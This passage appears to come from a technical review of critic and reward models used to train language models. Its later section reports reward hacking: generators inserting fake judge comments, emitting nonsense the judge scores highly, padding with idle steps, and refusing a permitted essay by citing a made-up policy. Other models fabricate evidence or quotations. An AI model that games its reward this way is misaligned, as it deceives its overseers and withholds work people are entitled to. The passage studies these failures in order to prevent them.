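One possible reason is that a fixed test doesn't contain the stories the generator will write during training. The kind of mistake also matters, because consistent errors do more harm in training than random ones, as with false alarms about code.

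The direct judges' lead may be partly an artefact of how the judges were trained and evaluated. The direct judges learned by imitation and the reasoning judges by GRPO, so reasoning is not the only difference between them. The reference judge also gives direct verdicts, so it may share the direct judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had a different and much larger Qwen model compare stories from both groups, it preferred the direct group's story in 42 of 80 cases, barely more than half. The safer conclusion is only that accuracy on a fixed test is not enough to choose a critic for training.

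Training the judge for the task also made a large difference. In a separate set of comparisons with its own rating scale, a 4-billion-parameter generator peaked at a rating of 961 with a trained direct judge of the same size and 476 with an untrained one.

### How small can a value model be?

PPO's value model is usually as large as the generator. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tried much smaller ones in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025). A value model with 0.6 billion parameters helped an 8-billion-parameter generator improve, though less than a full-sized one did. For a 14-billion-parameter generator, a single value model with 1.7 billion parameters was too weak, but one with 4 billion worked.

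Their method, AsyPPO, uses two small value models and averages their predictions. Averaging helps little if both models start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same data, because their predictions are then nearly identical. The researchers therefore split the generator's attempts at each problem, typically 32, evenly between the two, so that both see every problem but learn from different attempts.

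AsyPPO also uses the disagreement between its two critics. It drops the 20% of tokens on which they agree most from the generator's update, on the theory that the generator has little left to learn from those tokens. PPO can include a bonus that keeps the generator's choices varied, and AsyPPO excludes the 20% of tokens with the most disagreement from this bonus.

With this method, two 1.7-billion-parameter value models could train the 14-billion-parameter generator. Two 4-billion-parameter value models did best, beating GRPO by about three points on average over four mathematics benchmarks. Peak memory use was about 20% lower than with a full-sized value model, and each training step took about 20 seconds less.

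However, these small value models only had to supply a baseline, which can be rough, because the published settings for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter generators set λ to 1. Some of the improvement also came from dropping tokens, which added about six points in a test that reused each batch of attempts four times. AsyPPO therefore shows that small value models can make training more stable and efficient, but not that they can find a faulty step.

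When Liu and colleagues tried four sizes of value model with an 8-billion-parameter generator, the generator's best score still rose steadily with value-model size. They recommend the largest value model that fits in memory. Adding more than two value models brought little benefit. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, by contrast, value models that answer in one pass did not become reliably more accurate as they grew. A larger value model may help training in ways that its accuracy doesn't measure, but the two studies also used different generators and methods.

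*VETTA* (2026), which trains agents and estimates values for whole turns as well as single tokens, got better results with a smaller value model. It compared value models with 2, 8 and 28 layers on simulated household tasks and online shopping. On both, the two-layer model took less time and led to higher success rates than the full 28-layer model. This is notable because assigning credit to turns and tokens is harder than supplying one baseline for a whole attempt.

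Extra information can also make up for a critic's smaller size. Liang and colleagues gave smaller value models one successful and one failed attempt as examples. These models explained 66% and 63% of the variation in rewards for the two generators tested, compared with 45% and 56% for generator-sized value models without the examples. The generators scored 47.8% and 49.9%, still ahead of the best method without a critic. But explaining variation in rewards is different from assigning credit to steps, as the earlier tests of value models showed.

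A small value model can save at most the time that a value model adds to each generator update. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, updates with a value model took 27–40% longer than updates under a method without a critic.

### Can a weaker model's critiques help a stronger one?

A critique model doesn't have to solve the problem if a hint is enough for the generator to find its own mistake. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. They had a strong model answer a question, a weaker one criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it, without training either model.

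| Strong model | Weak critic | Test | First answer | After critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | Graduate-level science | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | Following instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The gain on the AIME is two more problems out of 60. The critic in that test solved only 40% of the problems itself.

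A second attempt can help even without a useful critique, but the researchers did not test the strong model revising its answer unaided or after criticising itself. With 16 attempts at each instruction-following task, the strong model got at least one right on 77.8% of tasks without critiques and 90.8% with them. The researchers then reused a single critique for all the attempts at a task, where possible choosing one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The score was still 88.0%, so much of the improvement may have come from the chance to revise.

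On the science questions, the gain grew from 1.5 points with a single attempt to 6.6 points when at least one of 16 attempts had to be correct. These multiple-choice questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. A critique would therefore raise the 16-attempt score even if it only made the strong model change its answer more often.

Jin and colleagues then used weak critiques in training. As in the self-distillation experiments described earlier, they trained the generator without a critique to match the same generator with one. With a 1.7-billion-parameter critic and a 4-billion-parameter generator, accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. With the Phi-4 pair, instruction-following improved from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%.

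The critic was weak, but training also used other supervision. It kept a critique only if the revised answer passed a correctness check and the critique was relevant and useful. The method therefore still depends on being able to check answers, and it doesn't show that a weak critic could supervise a stronger generator on problems whose answers nobody can check.

### CTRL: training a separate copy

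*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts the critic and the generator as two copies of the same 32-billion-parameter coding model, then trains only the critic, using a method called CTRL.

The critic first learned to imitate critiques written by a model that could see a program's test results, which the critic itself could not see. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the critic wrote several critiques of the same program, and the generator revised the program after each one. A critique earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed all the tests and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compared the critiques' rewards with each other. The researchers had also tried PPO, but its value model gave noisy estimates and training was unstable.

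A critique can do harm as well as good, because the generator may revise a program that was already right:

success after revision = success before + programs fixed − programs spoiled

The table breaks the results down in this way for CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems. Each figure is a percentage of all programs, and the generator is always the original 32-billion-parameter model.

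| Critic | Fixed | Spoiled | Success after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88 |
| The generator itself, untrained | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| After imitation | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4o | 4.85 | 2.06 | 10.67 |
| The generator itself, shown test results | 3.88 | 0 | 11.76 |

Self-critique barely helped, because the model broke almost as many programs as it fixed. Reinforcement learning helped mainly by teaching the critic to leave good programs alone. The trained critic did as well as the untrained model did when it could see test results, and better than GPT-4o, a stronger programmer.

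The trained critic also helped GPT-4o on these problems. GPT-4o solved 20.6% alone, 21.0% after criticising itself once, and 23.0% after one critique from the smaller, trained critic. After five rounds, it solved 20.6% with self-critique and 25.5% with the trained critic.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o scored 33.4% with the trained critic, 34.8% with its own critiques and 35.4% with critiques from the untrained coding model. Averaged over three benchmarks, one round with the trained critic gave 44.8% and one round of self-critique gave 44.4%. A weaker critic can help a stronger generator, but this one didn't do so reliably.

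CTRL compares a trained critic with an untrained one. Xie, Chen and colleagues did not train a single model to both generate and critique, so CTRL does not test whether a separate critic is better, although it is often read as support for separate critics. In the Bi-NAC experiments described earlier, a single model in both roles did as well as two separate copies.

### Critique-RL: rewarding the verdict as well as the advice

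A critic that starts a revision has to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) and write comments that lead to better answers (helpfulness). AutoMathCritique, a 2024 project involving some of the researchers behind Critique-RL, used critiques from a stronger model for training. Studies from that period also often used an answer checker during testing to decide which answers to revise, so the critic's own verdict hardly mattered.

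Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics without either kind of help. They first rewarded the critic only for the generator's revision, much as CTRL does. When the reward was 1 for a right revised answer, the critic became too cautious. It rarely led the generator to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it fixed few wrong answers. They then gave a reward of 1 for fixing a wrong answer and 0.2 for preserving a right one. This critic fixed more wrong answers but also led the generator to change more right answers to wrong ones.

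In both cases, the critic became better at judging one kind of answer and worse at judging the other. Rewarding the critic for the generator's revision tests the critic's verdict only indirectly. If the critic raises a false objection, the generator may ignore it and keep its correct answer, and the critic is then rewarded for a wrong verdict.

Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is right and 0 otherwise. In the second, the reward is

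reward = (1 if the revised answer is right, else 0) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is right, else 0) − β₂ × distance from the stage-one critic

The last term keeps the critic's outputs close to those it learned in the first stage, and β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each part. The table shows results on MATH for a critic and a fixed generator, each with 7 billion parameters.

| Critic's training | Accuracy after revision | Verdicts that were right |
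|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.7% | – |
| Imitation only | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| CTRL's method, rewarding only the revision | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

Training in two stages may matter less than rewarding the critic for correct verdicts. With 3-billion-parameter models, skipping the first stage lowered accuracy only from 48.6% to 47.6%, since the second stage also rewards correct verdicts. Wrong verdicts still reduced accuracy after both stages. The 7-billion-parameter pair's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 63.1% when an answer checker, instead of the critic, decided which answers to revise.

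The critic helped less when the generator was much stronger than it. A 7-billion-parameter critic raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter generator on MATH-500 from 79.1% to 80.3%. The critic's verdicts were right 89.2% of the time, compared with about 79% for accepting every answer. A critic trained only by imitation was right 80.2% of the time, barely better than accepting every answer.

Xi and colleagues tested whether a separate critic was worthwhile by comparing it with training the 7-billion-parameter generator instead. All figures are for the MATH benchmark.

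| Method | Trained part | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, one answer | Generator | 49.8% |
| The same, most common of 12 answers | Generator | 56.8% |
| SCoRe, in which a model corrects its own answer | Generator | 56.5% |
| Critique-RL, answer, critique and revision | Separate critic | 58.4% |

This is one of the better results for critics, because one critique and one revision helped more than taking a vote over 12 answers from a trained generator. But SCoRe, which needs only one model, achieved most of the same advantage over ordinary training, and the separate critic added 1.9 points. The comparison did not equalise training computation, and the critic has to run every time someone uses the system.

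Neither stage checks whether the critic found the right step. The critic marks each step, but its reward depends only on its verdict on the final answer and on the revision.

### One model that reasons and critiques

Sharing parameters saves memory and lets a model assess each step right after writing it. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to add a short critique and a verdict of 1 or 0 after every step.

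The model first imitated about 5,000 solutions with critiques written by GPT-5. It then trained with GRPO, earning one reward for a correct answer and another for a correct verdict on that answer. The second reward applied only to the critique tokens, so the model couldn't improve its score as a critic by changing how it reasoned. Nobody labelled the intermediate steps, but the researchers expected rewarding the last verdict to improve the earlier verdicts too.

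The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The figures for steps rely on labels from GPT-5 mini.

| Training | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Wrong steps caught | Right steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.4% | 98.8% | 31.1% | 94.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without the reward for verdicts | 21.2% | 95.7% | 31.6% | 93.9% |
| With the reward for verdicts | 42.6% | 89.8% | 57.3% | 85.1% |

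Rewarding one verdict per attempt made the model better at judging steps, but it still missed more than half of its own wrong answers and more than 40% of its wrong steps.

The critiques did not help the model solve problems. After training, it solved 48.4% with critiques switched on and 48.5% with them off. Both scores are well above the original model's 41.2%, but the study did not include a version trained only to reason, so learning to critique may have contributed nothing to the improvement. On AIME problems, the critiques increased the number of tokens written by about 44%.

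Solving problems and writing critiques may compete as skills. Training the model to imitate the critiques lowered its accuracy at solving problems from 41.2% to 39.1%. During reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues switched between rewarding reasoning and rewarding critiques every 40 updates to keep the two goals from interfering. Chen and colleagues saw a similar conflict in their 3-billion-parameter model, although their best results came from training one model for both tasks.

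Larger models were not always better at judging these steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.4 on a measure that combines accuracy on right and wrong steps, while seven separate process reward models with up to 8 billion parameters scored between 53.9 and 65.9. The comparison favours the smaller model in that the solutions were its own and were divided into much shorter steps than the other models normally handled. However, the researchers tuned the process reward models' pass marks on the test data, which favours those models.

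Xu and colleagues also used the verdicts for credit assignment, the purpose for which the strong claim values critics. They gave each step extra credit based on the model's verdicts on the steps that followed it:

extra credit for a step = sum over later steps of (verdict − average verdict) ÷ standard deviation of the verdicts

The share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, while the share solved in at least one of eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. The researchers did not consider this a robust gain. A critic that misses 40% of wrong steps may be too inaccurate to assign credit, but the formula also has weaknesses. It rewards correctness rather than progress, and it can give a step more credit just because many correct steps follow it.

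### Is computation better spent on the critic or the generator?

Testing the strong claim requires an experiment that varies the sizes of the generator and the critic independently and compares combinations that use the same amount of training compute. None of these studies does both. A preliminary test by Xie, Chen and colleagues comes closest to a full grid, pairing three generator sizes with three critic sizes. The critics were untrained but could see test results. The table shows how much a critique and revision changed the number of CodeContests problems solved.

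| Generator (parameters) | 7-billion critic | 14-billion critic | 32-billion critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | −33% | +22% | −11% |
| 14 billion | −9% | −9% | +9% |
| 32 billion | 0% | +30% | +50% |

Larger critics generally did better, and the largest gain came from pairing the two largest models. But the smallest generator did worse with the largest critic than with no critic. The unrounded changes are all multiples of one ninth, one tenth or one eleventh, depending on the row, which suggests that each generator solved only about ten problems unaided. If so, most of the changes represent a difference of one to three problems, which is too few to rank the critics.

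Raychev and colleagues compare two generator-judge pairs, each with 12 billion parameters in total. The pair with the larger generator won with direct judges, 1,645 to 1,513, while the pair with the larger judge won with reasoning judges, 1,488 to 1,402. The researchers point out, however, that equal numbers of parameters do not mean equal computation.

A rough estimate can correct for this. A model performs about two operations per parameter to read or write a token, and about six to train on one. For each pair of stories, the generator writes both and trains on both, and a frozen copy of it reads both. The judge reads both stories twice, once in each order. If each story has L tokens, the cost per pair is about

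L × (20 × generator's parameters + 8 × judge's parameters)

By this estimate, an 8-billion-parameter generator with a 4-billion-parameter judge uses 192 billion operations per token of story length. A 4-billion-parameter generator with a 14-billion-parameter judge needs the same number. With direct judges, these combinations were rated 1,645 and 1,630 respectively, and a 15-point lead means winning only 52% of comparisons. For the same computation, enlarging the judge worked about as well as enlarging the generator.

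The estimate leaves out the compute needed to train the judge, which is greater for the larger one, and it doesn't apply to reasoning judges, which also have to generate text. But a judge is needed only during training. If the two generators are about equally good, the smaller one is the better choice because it takes half as much compute to run afterwards. Critique models such as those of CTRL and Critique-RL are still needed after training, because the generator uses their comments each time it revises an answer.

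## What happens when the generator is trained to satisfy its critic?

Training a generator against a critic makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether or not the scores are accurate. A critic that scores ordinary outputs well can still fail in training, because the generator produces many unusual outputs and training reinforces the ones the critic overrates. The harm depends on how much of the reward the critic determines.

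| What the critic decides | What an accurate critic adds | What the generator gains by fooling it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reward | Training on tasks that no program can check | Full marks for a worthless answer |
| A reward for each step | Credit for single steps, even in failed attempts | Extra reward for padding |
| How to divide a fixed reward among the steps | Credit for single steps | More credit for steps that only look useful |
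| A baseline | Less noise in training | Nothing |

The more a critic decides, the more it can teach and the more its mistakes cost.

### When the critic sets the whole reward

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described such a failure to Patel in an October 2025 interview. A language model judged solutions to math problems, and its verdict was the generator's only reward. Training went well until the reward jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly but turned into "dhdhdhdh", and the judge gave this nonsense full marks. Such an input is called an adversarial example. Nothing like it had appeared in the judge's training data.

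Developers can add nonsense that the judge scored highly to its training data with a score of zero, but Karpathy expects the retrained judge to have other weaknesses. He guessed that training against a language-model judge might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. In some published experiments, training worked for longer but still eventually failed, which supports his general point.

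In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a generator on competition-style mathematics using only the verdicts of a smaller, frozen judge. The generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The generator learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all of them did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

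A judge that reasons before scoring can fail too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to reproduce gpt-oss-120B's scores, used them to train generators to follow general instructions, and then had gpt-oss-120B grade the generators. When the judges scored without reasoning first, every generator got high scores from its judge but low grades from gpt-oss-120B. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this.

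When the judges reasoned before grading, the grades from gpt-oss-120B also kept rising, but the generators had not become more helpful. After 1,100 training steps, one generator refused a request for an essay on personal habits. It cited a made-up platform policy against writing essays, then marked the response as finished and added a note praising the refusal. The researchers inspected 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

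Rewriting gpt-oss-120B's instructions to guard against this trick didn't stop it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, this 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120B on a fixed test did not predict these results. A 14-billion-parameter direct judge scored 87.8 for agreement, where 100 is perfect, while a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Generators got high final grades only when trained with reasoning judges that had learned from gpt-oss-120B's written reasoning. Those trained with other reasoning judges or with direct judges got low grades. The judges that learned from this reasoning may have inherited gpt-oss-120B's weaknesses, so that the same outputs misled them and gpt-oss-120B alike.

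Direct judges did better in the creative-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, but the final evaluator there also gave direct verdicts. In both studies, the more successful judges worked the same way as the model that graded the results, so neither study settles which kind of judge produces better generators.

Training a model to persuade may also make it worse at recognising its own false claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models that were trained by reinforcement learning to argue a case to a judge model, and that made up evidence. To test whether the models recognised their fabrications, the researchers stopped the argument just before a made-up claim and had the judge ask the model about that claim directly. As training went on, the fabrications became more obvious, but the models became worse at recognising them. This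 is a particular concern when one model is both generator and critic, as in AC2, because learning to persuade could then damage the critic too.

### When the critic rewards each step

If training adds up the step scores, every extra step that looks sound raises the total. The table shows this with invented scores for the counting problem.

| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
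| Right answer in three sound steps | +0.6, +0.6, +0.6 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| The failed attempt from the opening section | +0.6, +0.6, −0.8, −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| The same failed attempt with ten more idle remarks | The same four, plus ten of +0.6 | +6.2 | −0.8 |

The padded failure earns more than three times as much as the right answer.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that adding up scores is the main reason process reward models fail in training. They trained a process reward model on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to reward a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. With summed scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. In one example, a failed nine-step attempt, the first three steps only discuss how to approach the problem. Summing gave those steps credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and gave negative credit to all six steps of the actual solution.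 Training on such credits teaches a generator to discuss problems without solving them.

Their method, PURE, judges an attempt by its worst step. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get 0. Idle remarks can no longer raise the total. But in the counting problem, the insight and the double count would both get −0.8, so the credit is still coarse. The experiments used a smoother version of this rule:

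adjusted score = score × e^(−score/T) / Σ e^(−score/T)

The sum runs over all steps in the attempt. With T at 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the double count gets 99.8% of the total weight. Training can then add up the adjusted scores as usual.

| Reward for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.5 |
| Step scores, summed | about 30 (at step 80) |
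| Step scores, worst step | 49.3 |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3 |
| Worst step, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

With PURE, step scores alone worked about as well as checking every final answer. The methods that used step scores also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps. The mixture in the last row led correct answers alone by 5 points, but 4.5 of those points come from nine extra problems solved on the 2023 AMC, so the lead is less reliable than it looks. With two other generators, the same mixture led by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

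When the process reward model was the only source of reward, PURE delayed the failure but did not prevent it. At training step 270, the step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The generator had learned to reply with phrases such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing. The process reward model scores each step without information about whether more steps will follow, and a polite phrase contains no error that would lower the minimum step score.

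Averaging the step scores leads to a different kind of padding. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes generators whose reward gave the average step score a weight of 40%. They learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps, because more correct steps dilute a wrong one. In an attempt with three correct steps and one wrong step, 75% of the steps are correct. Splitting the three correct steps into 30 raises that share to 97%, which would increase the reward by about 0.09 without improving the solution. Under other reward formulas, generators put the whole solution into a single step.

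These forms of padding work because the critic scores correctness. Padding would earn no extra reward if the critic scored true advantages, because their sum doesn't depend on the number of steps.

Some earlier methods also constrain the total reward. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that process rewards led to nonsensical text and unnecessary steps, and reduced the problem by bounding the total. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) ties the reward for each step to the final result. Its method remained stable, while with two other kinds of step reward, the reward scores rose quickly as the generator became repetitive and less accurate.

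### When the critic only divides a fixed reward

*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a 2025 proposal on the forum LessWrong, prevents the critic from setting the size of the reward. The outcome of the task determines whether an attempt earns a reward. Separate reviewer models then read the reasoning, explain which steps contributed to the result, and direct the reward to those steps. To limit mistakes, training uses only judgements that several reviewers agree on.

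The proposal also aims to make written reasoning more honest. Reviewers can see only what the generator writes, so it gets no credit for useful thinking it leaves out. The author had planned experiments but had no results to report.

According to the proposal, a generator that games the reviewer is only "playing a zero-sum game against itself", because it can move reward between parts of an attempt but can't increase the total. This is true within one attempt, but training also compares the different steps that a generator might write at the same point, and how the reward is divided affects that comparison.

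Suppose a success brings a reward of 1. After the insight in the counting problem, the generator writes either a plain remark or one that announces a crucial breakthrough. The reviewer assigns 0.2 of the reward to the plain remark and 0.8 to the one announcing a breakthrough.

| Remark | Chance of success afterwards | Share of the reward | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
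| Boastful but harmless | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Boastful and distracting | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

Training makes the boastful remark more common, even if the remark distracts the generator so much that the chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.2. It also strengthens the insight less, because some of the insight's credit goes to the remark. This happens because training acts on the credit that each step receives, and here the worse remark receives more. That counts against the proposal's argument that gaming which doesn't improve reasoning will die out because it doesn't improve performance.

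One version of the proposal rewards every token in a step that the reviewers consider useful, without fixing the total reward, so a generator could increase its reward by making more of its steps look useful. *CriticSearch* avoids this by dividing a fixed amount of reward among the good turns.

Rewarding only successful attempts still protects against a generator that earns reward by writing nonsense, as Karpathy's did. To remove the advantage of boasting as well, credit has to depend on how each step changed the chance of success. PROVER's continuations estimate this change directly, so a remark that only impresses the critic gains little.

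### When the critic supplies only a baseline

The generator gains nothing by fooling a critic that serves only as a baseline, provided that the critic's estimate doesn't depend on the token being judged. This is the case with λ at 1, where a wrong estimate only adds noise. But with λ at 0, a boastful remark that raises the critic's estimate from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing the chance of success gets a credit of +0.4, so training makes similar remarks more common.

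Lowering λ therefore gives the critic more influence as well as reducing noise. A critic used only as a baseline can't be gamed this way, but it can only make learning more efficient. Wen and colleagues limit the risk in AC2 by setting λ to 0 only on problems where the critic has passed its reliability test.

### Training the critic along with the generator

A frozen critic can fail even when nobody trains the generator against it. *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents*, from the cloud company Nebius, describes a programming agent that used a critic to choose its next actions. In attempts that eventually failed, the critic's scores rose as the work went on, because the search kept finding actions the critic overrated. Nebius notes that retraining the critic on the new attempts helps but is expensive.

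*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator and critic together and uses an outside validator to check the critic's claims. In one task, the generator writes a short biography and the critic picks one fact that is likely to be wrong. The validator checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. The critic therefore gets no reward for inventing faults, much as in DeepSeekMath-V2, where a second model checks whether reported faults are real.

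After this training, an 8-billion-parameter generator wrote eight-sentence biographies in which 88.9% of the facts were correct. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed almost six times as many checks. Training against a fixed reward model reached 72.3%. However, the validator also measured the final results, so some of the improvement may be specific to that tool.

The next table shows what happened to a 4-billion-parameter generator when the researchers changed one part of the method.

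| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Critic stays frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic and generator train together | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With random verdicts, the generator did slightly worse than with no training, so the method depends on a reliable validator. With the frozen critic, a slightly higher share of the generator's facts were correct, partly because it wrote fewer of them. Wu and colleagues see this as evasion, though a reader who cares most about avoiding errors might prefer these biographies.

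The frozen critic also became less effective in a programming task, where the critic proposes tests that a program might fail. The share of its tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the retrained critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the generator was small: it solved 93.3% of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval with the retrained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

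Retraining also helps a critic that gives advice. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, found that a frozen critic's advice became less useful as the generator improved, because early mistakes are coarse and later ones are subtle. In their method, ECHO, the generator revises an attempt after reading a critique, and the environment scores both versions. The critic's reward is

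reward = ln[(1 − score before + η) / (1 − score after + η)]

where η is a small constant that keeps the result finite. With η near 0, improving a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns the critic about 0.69, while improving it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.06. This encourages the critic to keep looking for small faults in good attempts. On four sets of agent tasks, the average score was 77.9 with ECHO and 70.6 with GRPO for a 4-billion-parameter generator, and 79.0 and 74.1 for one with 7 billion.

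*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to tasks without checkable answers. It trains the critic on the current generator's revisions, then trains the generator on the best of those revisions, and repeats. This keeps the critic up to date with the generator. But without an outside check, retraining can't correct errors that the critic shares with whatever scores the revisions.

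The Google DeepMind experiment shows how a critic can exploit a weak judge. The researchers added a critic that argued against each solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The same model served as both generator and critic, and training improved it in both roles. The generator stopped impersonating the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held steady, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic. Training on correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy. Frozen critics did not help in preliminary tests.

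But the critic also learned to win. Without a word limit, it exploited the judge's preference for length by writing long critiques, and it soon won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. With a weaker judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. RLAC's validator would catch such fabrications, but it works only on claims that a tool can check.

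### Auditing the critic

Developers can also audit the critic by comparing its estimates with real outcomes on a sample of problems, as AC2 does. AC2 then uses the audit results as training data. On problems that have passed the reliability test and are not audited, the critic learns from the average of its own later estimates, so without audits an error could reinforce itself. An audit takes a lot of compute because a whole attempt can run to 50,000 tokens.

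PURE used real outcomes more directly by rewarding correct answers on 800 of its 8,000 training problems. This was enough to prevent the collapse into empty replies.

Final-answer checks also have weaknesses. In another run with the same mixture, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. At step 361, the answer checker began to accept some long, highly repetitive solutions because their final answers were right. The process reward model didn't catch the repetition either, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving such solutions a reward of 0, but the generator learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition detector missed.
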